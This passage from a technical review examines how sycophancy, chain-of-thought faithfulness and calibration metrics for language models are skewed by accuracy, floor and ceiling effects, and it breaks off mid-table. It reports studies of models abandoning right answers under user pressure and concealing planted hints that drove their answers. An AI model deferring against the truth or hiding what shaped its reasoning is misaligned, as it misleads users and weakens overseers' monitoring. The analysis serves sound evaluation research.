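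Seo and colleagues also measured how often models dropped right answers that the user had endorsed, which serves as a partial control of this kind. More accurate models gave in to wrong opinions less often (a correlation of −0.73), but they also dropped endorsed answers less often (−0.80). Less accurate models may therefore look sycophantic partly because their answers change easily for any reason. By a rough calculation from the published correlations, holding the rate of dropping endorsed answers constant weakens the link between accuracy and giving in from −0.73 to −0.62. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 14 models, but it suggests that general instability explains only a small part of the link.

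### SycoLens: pressure near the point of indecision

In October 2026, Huang and Zhang published SycoLens, a test protocol that compares each trial with a matched control. A trial consists of a question, an answer already in the conversation, one line from the user and a request for a final answer. The control is identical except that it omits the user's line. Huang and Zhang ran 762,018 of these replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly with the 240 short moral stories mentioned earlier. The stories have no reference answer, so the test measures how far a user moves a verdict but not whether the move is an error.

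Some of the user's lines stated the opposite verdict, such as "I'm fairly confident this was wrong," and others disputed the answer without naming a verdict, such as "I don't think your answer is right." The models' rankings under the two types of line were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. The fairly confident opinion changed GPT-5 mini's verdicts 38.1 percentage points more often than the control did, but the mild dispute added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7 points. A paper that used only one of these lines could therefore find either model more sycophantic, depending on which line it chose.

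To find out where the changes occurred, Huang and Zhang calculated how close each model was to indecision on each story before any pressure. They call this boundary proximity:

u = 1 − |2p − 1|

Here p is the share of the model's 21 initial verdicts that fall on one side. The value of u is 0 when all 21 agree and close to 1 when they split almost evenly. Huang and Zhang counted a story as near the boundary when u was at least 0.35, so at least 4 of the 21 verdicts had to disagree with the rest.

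The effect of the fairly confident opinion was 39.7 points larger on stories near the boundary than on stories with unanimous verdicts. For the mild dispute, it was 36.5 points larger. Claude Sonnet 5 is an extreme case, with an effect of 91.7 points on its ten stories near the boundary, 17.5 points on the unanimous ones and 25.5 points overall.

An overall score therefore depends on how many questions a model is sure of. This is the same problem as outcome mix, except that the answers are divided by certainty instead of correctness.

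Uncertainty explains only part of the effect. In the three models that the opinion moved most, stories with unanimous verdicts supplied 53% to 60% of the total effect. The effect on each of these stories was smaller, but they made up 175 to 223 of the 240 stories in each model. Removing every uncertain item from a test would reduce these models' flip rates, but not to near zero.

Even a matched control does not fully remove regression toward the model's own distribution. When Huang and Zhang started from a model's own unusual verdict, nine of ten models returned to their usual verdict 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion than in the control. What the user said made little difference, except that agreeing with the unusual verdict reduced the changes in eight of the ten models. Even when the user agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned the unusual verdict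 about 39% of the time. Almost any remark from a user seems to prompt some reconsideration, and the control has no such remark. Huang and Zhang's main analysis avoids most of this problem by starting from the answer a model usually gives.

Huang and Zhang also found a floor effect when they tested whether a written rationale protects an answer from pressure. Across nine models, adding the model's own rationale to a bare verdict reduced the effect of the fairly confident opinion by 3.1 points. But four of the nine had hardly moved even with a bare verdict, so the rationale had almost nothing to reduce. In the other five, where the bare-verdict effect exceeded 5 points, the reduction was 6.3 points. They made this split after seeing the data, and selecting models for a high bare-verdict effect tends to exaggerate the later drop. Still, the nine-model average understates how much a rationale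 can help models that the opinion sways.

SycoLens also used a second set of questions, which could show whether a flip improved the answer. These questions asked whether a counter in a small program would end above or below a threshold. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 22 of 24 pilot questions right even after 128 steps, which left too few uncertain answers to study. This ceiling effect excluded the two strong models from the comparison.

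Huang and Zhang compared how often pressure overturned wrong and right answers in the six remaining models. A wrong answer is often an unusual one for the model, so the model may drop it just by returning to its usual answer. To account for this, they made the comparison separately for questions the model usually got right and questions it usually got wrong, then averaged the two results. Averaging cancels the tendency to return to the usual answer if it is equally strong in both groups. When the pressure was a fairly confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

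The replies help explain the difference. Under four of the six polite lines, the share of Sonnet 4.6's replies with written calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and most of those replies ended on the correct side. Haiku 4.5 often switched without showing any work. A plain flip rate would count Sonnet 4.6's corrections and Haiku 4.5's unexplained switches the same way.

### The SycEval audit

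In September 2026, Gupta and colleagues audited SycEval and found that the wording of an objection can push a flip rate toward 0% or 100%. The original study had compared objections made after the model's answer with preemptive ones made alongside the question. On algebra, preemptive objections produced more sycophancy (61.75% against 56.52%), which Fanous and colleagues attributed to timing. But at the two weakest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, the preemptive objections included an alternative answer while the later ones stated only that the model was wrong, so the comparison mixed the effect of timing with the effect of naming an answer.

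Gupta and colleagues added the missing condition, an objection that follows the model's answer and names an alternative. The table shows their multiple-choice results for Llama-3.1-8B, with 20 draws for each of 120 questions. The last row uses the same objection as the second but omits the exclamation marks and the word "CONCISE" from SycEval's request for a short reply.

| Objection | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Follow rate |
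|---|---|---|---|
| After the answer, no alternative named | 29.3% | 44.2% | 28.2% |
| After the answer, alternative named | 59.2% | 96.0% | 77.1% |
| Preemptive, alternative named | 22.7% | 73.7% | 44.0% |
| After the answer, alternative named, plainer request | 67.5% | 97.1% | 81.7% |

When both objections name an answer, the preemptive one is 33.1 points less effective. The original comparison, between the first and third rows, makes preemptive objections look more effective. Gupta and colleagues tested five combinations of model and question format. Naming an answer raised the follow rate by 14.1 to 48.9 points, and the timing effect reversed in three of the five.

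The second and fourth rows show a ceiling effect. The plainer request raised the share of abandoned right answers by 8.3 points but raised the share of corrected mistakes, which was already 96.0%, by only 1.1. On the logit scale, the two increases are almost the same, 0.36 and 0.33. Gupta and colleagues relied on the follow rate for this model because the correction rate was above 95% in every condition where a later objection named an answer. But the follow rate averages over both kinds of question, so the ceiling still limits how much it can rise. Here it rose by 4.6 points, about half as much as the share of abandoned right answers.

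Qwen3-4B had the opposite problem. On multiple-choice questions, its timing effect did not reverse, and preemptive objections raised its follow rate by 20.2 points. But the model abandoned only 1.0% of its right answers when a later objection named an alternative. A reversal on its right answers would have required an even lower rate under preemptive objections, which was practically impossible. In two conditions of a related experiment on formatting instructions, the rate was 0.0%.

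To test whether this lack of room explained the exception, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions that Qwen3-4B answered in its own words, where its rate without a formatting instruction was 35.6%. The timing effect still did not reverse (+5.7 points, not significant), and the effect of naming an answer was again small compared with most other conditions. They concluded that the exception came from the model, not from a compressed score.

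This is a good way to test for a floor effect, but the 35.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the rate had room to fall. A length limit cut off 88.5% of the replies in that condition, and Gupta and colleagues did not use it for their comparisons. With SycEval's own request for a short reply, far fewer replies were cut off, and the follow rate was 25.5%, which still left plenty of room. Compression alone is therefore unlikely to have prevented a reversal. The result does not show that the timing effect is positive, because the 5.7-point estimate is not significant and is compatible with no effect.

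The audit also supports reporting the two directions separately. When Gupta and colleagues moved SycEval's formatting instruction from the objection to the original question, the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned on free-form questions fell by 11.9 points, from 54.7% to 42.8%, while its rate of corrections barely changed. The follow rate, which pools the two directions, fell by 5.1 points, less than half the improvement in the harmful direction.

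### Is a low flip rate real resistance?

Strong models may have low flip rates because they resist pressure well. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that larger models are up to 81.4% less sycophantic than smaller ones in the same family. This reduction is relative, so it could mean a fall from 60% to 11% or from 5% to 1%. Seo and colleagues also found that larger models gave in to wrong opinions less often, although most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters.

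Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain much of that trend, because the models had to supply a word or phrase, which makes a right guess much rarer than on a four-option test. The difficulty of the questions may even have raised the strong models' flip rates. On geography questions, the models abandoned 43% of their right answers at the hardest level and 11% at the easiest. A stronger model gets more hard questions right, so its right answers include more of the kind that models often abandon.

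Models with equal accuracy can have different flip rates. Arvin (2025), in *Check My Work?*, added students' suggestions to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both had a baseline accuracy of 84%, but GPT-4.1 switched to the suggested option on 6.2% of questions and GPT-4o on 4.4%. GPT-4.1 switched to options the student had not mentioned slightly less often than GPT-4o, so general instability does not explain its higher rate. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano, with 68% accuracy, switched to the suggested option on 18.8% of questions. That figure includes switches to right answers, and nano had twice as many wrong baseline answers to correct as the larger models.

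For the option a model first prefers to lose its lead, the pressure has to outweigh the model's preference for it. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured both quantities in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a right answer *a* and a wrong answer *b*, and calculated the truth margin:

S = ln P(a) − ln P(b)

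The margin is positive when the model prefers the right answer. If the margin is S₀ before pressure and Sₜ under pressure, the shift is Sₜ − S₀, and a flip occurs when S₀ is positive and Sₜ is negative. Suppose pressure lowers one model's margin from 5 to 2 and another's from 1 to −1. Only the second model flips, although the first model's margin shifted more. A low flip rate can therefore result from a strong initial preference for the right answer or from low sensitivity to pressure.

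De Marez and colleagues found that both explanations hold, but for different models. In base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, the margin grew with size while sensitivity to pressure rose slightly. Any gain in resistance among the larger base models therefore came from knowing the answers better. In instruction-tuned models, the margin grew faster with size and sensitivity fell. A more confident model can shift further in logits under the same pressure, so the researchers also compared shifts divided by the spread of each model's margins.

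For instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, a low flip rate at larger sizes thus partly reflects the metric's lower sensitivity. The larger margin also protects users, but we can infer little from it about whether a model would defer on a question where its preference is weak.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, studied answers in which a model seemed confident. They asked GPT-5.4 each question 50 times and six other models 100 times. They then had each model choose among four options, suggested a fifth that was always wrong, and counted how often the model switched. The table separates questions on which all the sampled answers agreed from the rest.

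| Model | Medical diagnosis, all agreed | Medical diagnosis, mixed | Economics, all agreed | Economics, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 48.2% | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9% | 53.2% | 11.8% | 29.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4% | 14.8% | 5.6% | 12.4% |

All four models switched more often when their sampled answers had been mixed, but they also switched on questions where all the sampled answers had agreed. Certainty does not explain the differences between models. Gemma 3 27B was among the most certain models in the study and Olmo 3.1 32B among the least, yet Gemma switched almost four times as often as Olmo on diagnosis questions when each was certain of its answer.

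The rates of switching under certainty are better read as upper limits on deference. Guo and colleagues call these switches pure sycophancy, which may be too strong. The suggested option was not among the four that the model had just chosen from, so it may sometimes have seemed better than the first choice. Switching was more common when the suggestion was the wrong answer that the model had picked most often in earlier samples. The study also had no matched control.

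The best evidence that a strong model resists social pressure comes from questions on which it is undecided, because there it has no large margin to keep its answer from flipping. In the SycoLens experiments, Claude Opus 5 did not move detectably even on stories near its boundary. When Huang and Zhang started from the model's own unusual verdicts, the opposing opinion changed its answers no more often than the control did. Claude Sonnet 5, also a recent and capable model, moved by more than 90 points near its boundary, so general capability alone does not produce this resistance.

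GPT-6 Astra was even closer to the floor. It changed 2 answers in 24,000 replays that started from its usual verdicts, both after the user asked "Are you sure?" When it started from an unusual verdict, it changed its answer after the same question in 8 of 44 open-ended replays. That sample was too small to establish a difference from the control, but it shows how much a near-zero rate can depend on the starting answer.

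A harder test might still separate models that tie near zero. *SPINE* (2026) challenges a model for up to 25 turns and bases each challenge on the model's previous reply. If one model changes its answer late in such a conversation and another doesn't, their tie on a single objection was a floor effect. The longer test would need its own control, with neutral messages in place of the challenges, because each request to reconsider also gives a model a chance to change its answer for other reasons.

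## Do measures of reasoning faithfulness track accuracy instead?

A model that keeps its right answers does well on a sycophancy test but poorly on one common test of reasoning faithfulness. Researchers ask each question twice, once with room for written reasoning and once without, and take an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning made no difference. An accurate model will keep most of its answers because it is right both times.

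### Answers that stay the same without reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, contributes to the answer. If the model would have given the same answer anyway, the reasoning may be post-hoc, or written after the conclusion was settled. The researchers cut the reasoning short after each sentence or inserted a mistake into it, and checked whether the final answer changed. To compare models of different sizes, they used the share of answers that are the same with and without reasoning, which takes less compute to measure and had closely matched the results of the other two tests.

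The models had between 810 million and 175 billion parameters and took eight multiple-choice tests. On six of them, the model with 13 billion parameters kept the fewest answers, and the results form a V when plotted against model size. Lanham and colleagues concluded that only models "of a certain capability level (but no higher)" seem to reason faithfully on a given task.

The agreement bound from the section on consistency means that a model with 95% accuracy in both conditions must score at least 90% for unfaithfulness, while one with 60% accuracy can score as low as 20%. The table applies this bound to the largest model. The last column summarizes how often the answer changed when the researchers cut the reasoning short, with higher values meaning that the answer depended more on the reasoning.

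| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Lowest possible share of unchanged answers | Dependence on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0% | 0.26 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 22% | 0.11 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 39% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 37% | 0.12 |
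| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 66% | 0.07 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 88% | 90% | 78% | 0.05 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 92% | 0.02 |

Lanham and colleagues were surprised that dependence on reasoning was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. Dependence was strongly related to accuracy itself, with a correlation of −0.94 between the second and last columns across the eight tests.

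The bound explains only some of these results. On ARC-Easy, reasoning could have changed at most 8% of the answers. On OpenBookQA, it could have changed up to 34% but actually changed fewer than 10%, so the model must also have repeated most of its mistakes. But a model that repeats a mistake may hold the same false belief with and without reasoning, and its reasoning may describe that belief truthfully. Lanham and colleagues also say that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

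They also suspected that ability explained the V-shaped pattern. A large model may be confident of the answer without writing anything, and the models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning. On addition problems, the share of unchanged answers rose with model size and was higher for easier sums. These explanations are plausible, but they concern whether a model needs to write its reasoning down, not whether the written reasoning is true.

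### A correction for favorite letters

The left side of the V could also arise because a weak model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and so gets the worst possible score for unfaithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on the same eight tests with three families of open models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion).

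To correct for favorite letters, they asked each question twice without reasoning, shuffled the options the second time, and counted how often the model chose the same letter. They then divided:

corrected score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

Before the correction, the results for the Pythia models formed a V-shaped curve with its lowest point at about 1 billion parameters. The correction made the V much shallower, because the smallest models had mostly been giving the same answer letter. The original TruthfulQA data lists the right option first, and the smallest Pythia model had 100% accuracy on it without reasoning. Shuffling the options reduced its accuracy to 26%.

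In the Llama 2 family, the share of unchanged answers rose with model size both before and after the correction, so Bentham and colleagues confirmed that larger models keep more answers once they can do the task. But the corrected score closely followed accuracy, which explained 74% of its variation across all models and tests, compared with 2.5% for the original score (R² = 0.025). They concluded that the measure was too simple and advised against using it to measure faithfulness.

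For capable models, the link with accuracy existed before the correction raised the overall R² from 0.025 to 0.74. The published results for Llama 2 alone, with the options in their original order, give an uncorrected R² of 0.85. Including the small Pythia models obscured the link because their accuracy was near chance while nearly 100% of their answers were unchanged.

Bentham and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They presented the answer options in one order when the model reasoned first and in a different order when it did not. The table shows the results for ARC-Easy. It omits FLAN-T5 because the published figures for that family on this test are identical for several model sizes.

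| Model | Unchanged answers, original order | Unchanged answers, different orders | Accuracy with reasoning, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 100.0% | 25.0% | 26.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 90.9% | 26.5% | 29.2% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 31.8% | 27.0% | 25.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 34.2% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.9% | 67.3% | 71.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 82.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

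With different orders, the left side of the V disappears, and the share of unchanged answers is within 4 points of accuracy for every model in the table. We would expect this from a model that knows some answers and guesses the rest, because it agrees with itself as often as it is correct. Across all models and tests, R² was 0.862.

### Why the corrected score rises with accuracy

The divisor in the correction differs between weak and strong models. A model that always answers "A" repeats its letter every time, so its divisor is 1. A model that knows the right answer chooses it wherever it moves, so with *K* options it repeats its letter only about one time in *K*, and its divisor is about 1/*K*. Bentham and colleagues do not tabulate the divisor, but they report that larger models repeated the same letter less often.

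Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers to a four-option test. On the rest it ignores the question, and two of its answers match with probability *q*, which is 0.25 for even guessing and 1 for a model that always falls back on "A". Written reasoning gives it no new knowledge. The corrected score is then

(*k* + (1 − *k*)*q*) / (*k*/4 + (1 − *k*)*q*)

| Accuracy | Guesses evenly: unchanged answers | Guesses evenly: corrected score | Falls back on "A": unchanged answers | Falls back on "A": corrected score |
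|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 100% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 75% | 3.0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 95% | 3.8 | 100% | 3.3 |

For the model that guesses evenly, the corrected score is four times its accuracy. For the one that falls back on "A", reasoning never changes an answer, but the score more than triples because the divisor shrinks. In both cases, the score rises although the model uses its reasoning no less than before. The formula therefore produces a strong correlation with accuracy, at least for models that roughly fit this description, so the correlation does not show that accurate models reason less faithfully. The corrected score can also reach 4, so it is no longer a share.

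The correction removes the false alarm for models that repeat one letter, since they score 1 instead of the maximum, but it can't make strong and weak models comparable.

### Tasks that a model can't do in its head

A fairer comparison needs tasks on which every model is at chance without written steps. Xin (2026) built one in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* A model is given four letters in four boxes and a list of 2 to 24 swaps, and writes out the full arrangement after each swap. There are 24 possible final arrangements, so chance is 4.2%. Without written steps, the models that could do the task averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps.

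Lanham and colleagues' measure would give the opposite result on this task. On the longer problems, Qwen3-14B had 100% accuracy with written steps and 3.9% without them, so at most 3.9% of its answers could have stayed the same and it would look almost perfectly faithful. Any model with 96% accuracy in both conditions on ARC-Easy must keep at least 92% of its answers, so it would look much less faithful.

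Xin used a more direct test, in which the model continued a partial solution in the prompt that included one possible but wrong arrangement. If the model relied on the written steps, its answer should follow from the wrong arrangement. In the Qwen3 family, the share of such answers rose from 18% at 0.6 billion parameters to nearly 100% at 14 billion. Across all 25 models, the correlation between this share and accuracy on the written steps was 0.99.

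As Xin points out, a model that can't keep track of the boxes also can't work out the answer that follows from a false arrangement edited into its steps. Xin therefore looked only at problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the edit. Among the 12 capable models, larger ones still followed the edit more often (a rank correlation of 0.80), and Xin concluded that accuracy alone doesn't explain how much models rely on their steps.

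This control covers only the steps before the edit. To follow the edit, a model must also carry out every later swap correctly, and small models make more mistakes on those swaps. When capable models did not follow the edit, they mostly ended on a different wrong arrangement. No model returned to the true arrangement in more than 6% of runs. Among runs that ended on either the edited or the true path, every capable model followed the edit at least 83% of the time, including Llama 3.2 3B, whose published rate is 29%. Much of the trend with size therefore seems to come from mistakes after the edit. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that larger models ignore their written steps when a task requires them.

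### Hint tests and their denominator

Hint tests instead measure whether the written reasoning mentions a planted hint that changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) follows the usual procedure. The hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, points to an option the model did not choose at first. A second model then judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Only questions where the first model switched to the hinted option count.

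The score's denominator is therefore the number of influenced answers, which can be very small for a model with high confidence in its answers. On 500 questions, a model that switches 40% of the time supplies 200 cases, while one that switches 2% of the time supplies 10. Each mention moves the second model's score by 10 percentage points, so the interval around that score is wide. The cases also differ in kind, because a strong model will mostly switch on the questions it finds hardest.

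Scores can also cluster near the limit of a scale. Zaman and Srivastava tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that, for every model, test and type of hint, at least 80% of the answers influenced by a hint came without a mention of it. When the hint was a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares, the figure was close to 100%, which would make differences between models hard to see.

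They argue that an unmentioned hint does not prove that the reasoning is unfaithful, because any explanation leaves things out. When they drew many responses per question, the chance that at least one of 16 influenced responses mentioned the professor rose to almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B. It stayed below 50% for the other two models, and it hardly rose for the metadata and black squares.

The high figure is less impressive than it looks, because 16 attempts can turn a low rate into a high one. If a model mentions the hint in 13% of responses, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%. At a rate of 3% the chance is 39%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%. The difference between the types of hint may therefore reflect how often single responses mention them, and does not necessarily separate incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. The 13% rate is the relevant one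 for someone monitoring a single response.

Zaman and Srivastava also have stronger evidence, from cases where the reasoning had not mentioned the hint. When they replaced this reasoning with three dots, the answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, so the reasoning had contributed to the answer.

### Chance hits on the hinted option

Models sometimes switch to the hinted option by chance. If a model changes its answer at random on a four-option question, it has three other options to choose from, only one of which is hinted, so it should land on one of the two unhinted options twice as often as on the hinted one. Let *p* be the share of answers that move to the hinted option and *q* the share that move to either of the other two. Then about *q*/2 of all answers move to the hinted option by chance, and about *p* − *q*/2 move there because of the hint.

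Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with a hint. Both mention the hint in half of the cases where it influenced their answer and never mention it when their answer changed at random.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that move to the hinted option | 160 | 52 |
| Answers that move to another option | 120 | 4 |
| Estimated chance hits | 60 | 2 |
| Answers changed by the hint | 100 | 50 |
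| Mentions of the hint | 50 | 25 |
| Faithfulness, uncorrected | 31% | 48% |
| Faithfulness, corrected | 50% | 50% |

The uncorrected score makes the weak model look much less faithful. The same-answer measure has the opposite bias and makes strong models look worse.

The correction assumes that random changes are spread evenly over the other options. It fails if the model already tends to choose the hinted option, and fails badly if that option is the right answer. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected problems that two small models had got wrong, suggested the right answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to it without mentioning the suggestion. When asked again without a hint, the models solved 59% of the same problems. Many of these switches could therefore have happened anyway, and Angdembay and colleagues apply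 the "unfaithful" label only to the sampled answer. A matched control without the hint directly measures how often the model reaches the hinted answer on its own.

Open-ended questions also limit accidental hits, because a random change of answer rarely lands on one particular wrong answer. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used open-ended puzzles and counted only those the model had first answered correctly. Its training method raised the share of influenced answers that acknowledged the hint to 34.0%, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative.

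A model can also mention a hint that had no effect. To account for this, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports F1, the harmonic mean of the usual score and precision. Precision falls when a model credits a hint for an answer it would have given anyway. Reasoning models had the highest F1 values, up to 61.7%.

However, F1 depends on how often the hints work. A model that credits every hint and switches its answer on 40% of questions has a precision of 40% and an F1 of 57%. A stronger model that also credits every hint but switches on only 5% has an F1 of 10%. F1 therefore penalizes indiscriminate mentions more heavily in models that are hard to influence.

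### Twelve models from 7 to 685 billion parameters

The broadest of these hint tests, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), covers 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The models answered 498 four-option questions with six types of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters used per token explained only 7% of the variation, and Young concluded that training method and model family matter more than size.

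Accuracy predicts the scores better than size does. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between baseline accuracy and faithfulness is 0.69, so accuracy accounts for about 47% of the variation in faithfulness. With only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.91. More accurate models tended to look more faithful here, whereas they look less faithful in the same-answer test.

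The shrinking denominator can't explain this result. The models switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs, and accurate models did not consistently switch less. DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 both had a baseline accuracy of about 87%, but DeepSeek-R1 switched 41.2% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 only 20.2%. Even accurate models may have followed the hints because some were explicit, such as a claim to have seen the answer key.

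Young did not correct for chance hits, but they probably explain only part of the differences. To bring Seed-1.6-Flash up to the overall average of 69.7%, chance hits would have to make up 43% of its influenced answers, or almost 10% of all its runs with a hint. By the calculation above, about another 19% of its runs would then have moved to an unhinted option. That much random switching is unlikely, because Young used a setting that makes a model's answers nearly deterministic.

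A model's faithfulness score also depends on which hints influence its answers. The models admitted using 79.4% of the hints that offered stolen information but only 35.5% of those that referred to the model's own earlier answer. A model with these rates would score 75% if nine tenths of its influenced answers came from stolen information and the rest from its earlier answers, and 57% if the split were even. Two models with the same rates could thus differ by 18 points because different hints influence them.

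The choice of judge can also create a ceiling. Young's main scores come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning really depended on the hint. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and then used a panel of models for the unclear cases, scored six of the 12 models above 90%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh by the first method, with 68.3%, and first by the second, with 98.9%. The correlation with accuracy was similar for both methods (0.69 and 0.75).

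A score can move from near its ceiling to its floor depending on which text researchers search. GPT-OSS-120B used words associated with the hint in 93.0% of its private reasoning and in 0.0% of its final answers. Rates also vary between studies. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints, while *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues, had reported 39%. Young attributes the gap partly to more explicit hints.

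### Right and wrong answers as separate problems

Neither kind of test can show whether a particular piece of reasoning is faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts judge more than 1,000 responses from four models to questions on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions. The experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or an argument built around a predetermined answer.

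Shen and colleagues found that accuracy and faithfulness can diverge. On algebra, Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B (88.6% against 75.3%), but experts judged more of its reasoning unfaithful (26.0% against 22.0%). This comparison is weak evidence because, with roughly 85 responses per model, the 4-point difference in unfaithfulness has a margin of error of about 13 points. The counts across all models are stronger evidence, since experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 185 right answers and faithful for 189 wrong ones.

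Measured faithfulness and accuracy are still related. Angdembay and colleagues reanalyzed the released data, whose counts differ somewhat from those in the paper. The reasoning was unfaithful for 107 of 789 right answers (13.6%) and 233 of 514 wrong ones (45.3%). If these rates applied to every model, one with 90% accuracy would have an unfaithfulness rate of 17%, and one with 40% accuracy would have a rate of 33%. The difference would again come only from the mix of right and wrong answers. Some of the link may arise because the experts could probably see whether an answer was right.

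Because 69% of the unfaithful reasoning accompanied wrong answers, a detector can do well just by spotting mistakes. Angdembay and colleagues compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfaithful response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one. Chance is 0.5. Marking every wrong answer as suspicious gave 0.696, and none of the automatic metrics did better. A prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, reached 0.782 on the full set of labeled responses.

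They then separated right answers from wrong ones, so that spotting mistakes no longer helped.

| Detector | All answers | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking every wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best automatic metrics | up to 0.65 | 0.63–0.67 | not distinguishable from 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Three of the metrics had some ability to identify unfaithful reasoning on right answers, but none was detectably better than chance on wrong answers, where most unfaithful reasoning occurred. The intervals were wide enough to allow a modest effect, with an upper limit of about 0.60 for one of the better metrics. The judge also did worse on wrong answers but remained clearly above chance.

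One of those metrics removes reasoning steps one at a time and measures how much the probability of the answer changes, on the assumption that the answer depends on the reasoning when the reasoning is faithful. It had an AUROC of 0.349 overall and 0.333 on right answers, so it usually rated unfaithful reasoning as more faithful and worked only with its scores reversed. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, while one that is justifying a predetermined answer can't. Strong models score poorly on Lanham and colleagues' test because they too can answer without the full reasoning.

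Even the claim that unfaithful reasoning is harder to detect in stronger models depends partly on accuracy. Shen and colleagues based it on detectors' F1 scores, which fall when unfaithful cases are rare. A detector that catches 80% of unfaithful reasoning and wrongly flags 20% of faithful reasoning has an F1 of 76% if 40% of responses are unfaithful, but only 55% if 15% are. On algebra, their random detector, which gives the chance level, scored 37.4% and 40.7% for the two small open models, but 10.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best judge also scored lower for the latter two (54.5% and 41.6%, against 67.8% and 73.3%), but because the chance level was lower too, this doesn't show that their reasoning is more deceptive. On questions about common misconceptions, the random detector scored 34.8% for both Gemini and Qwen2.5-7B, while the judge scored 50.9% for Gemini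 and 76.1% for Qwen, so a difference in chance level can't explain that gap.

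## Are stronger models better calibrated, or only right more often?

The usual calibration scores change with the share of right answers, much as the F1 scores of those detectors changed with the share of unfaithful reasoning. Suppose two models report 90% confidence in every answer, but one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%. By the most common measure, the first has a calibration error of 5 percentage points and the second has an error of 30, although neither model's confidence helps a user tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

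### How accuracy enters the two main scores

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares mean confidence with accuracy in each confidence bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* is the total number of answers. The Brier score, which uses no bins, is the average of (*c* − *z*)² over all answers, where *c* is the confidence in an answer and *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For both scores, lower is better and zero is perfect.

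If a model gives every answer the same confidence *q*, all its answers fall into one bin. With accuracy *a*, the ECE is simply |*a* − *q*|. For the Brier score, each right answer contributes (1 − *q*)² and each wrong one *q*², which gives

Brier = *a*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *a*)*q*² = *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*)

When *q* is above 0.5, the term 1 − 2*q* is negative, so every additional right answer improves the score. The table shows the results for *q* = 0.9.

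| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
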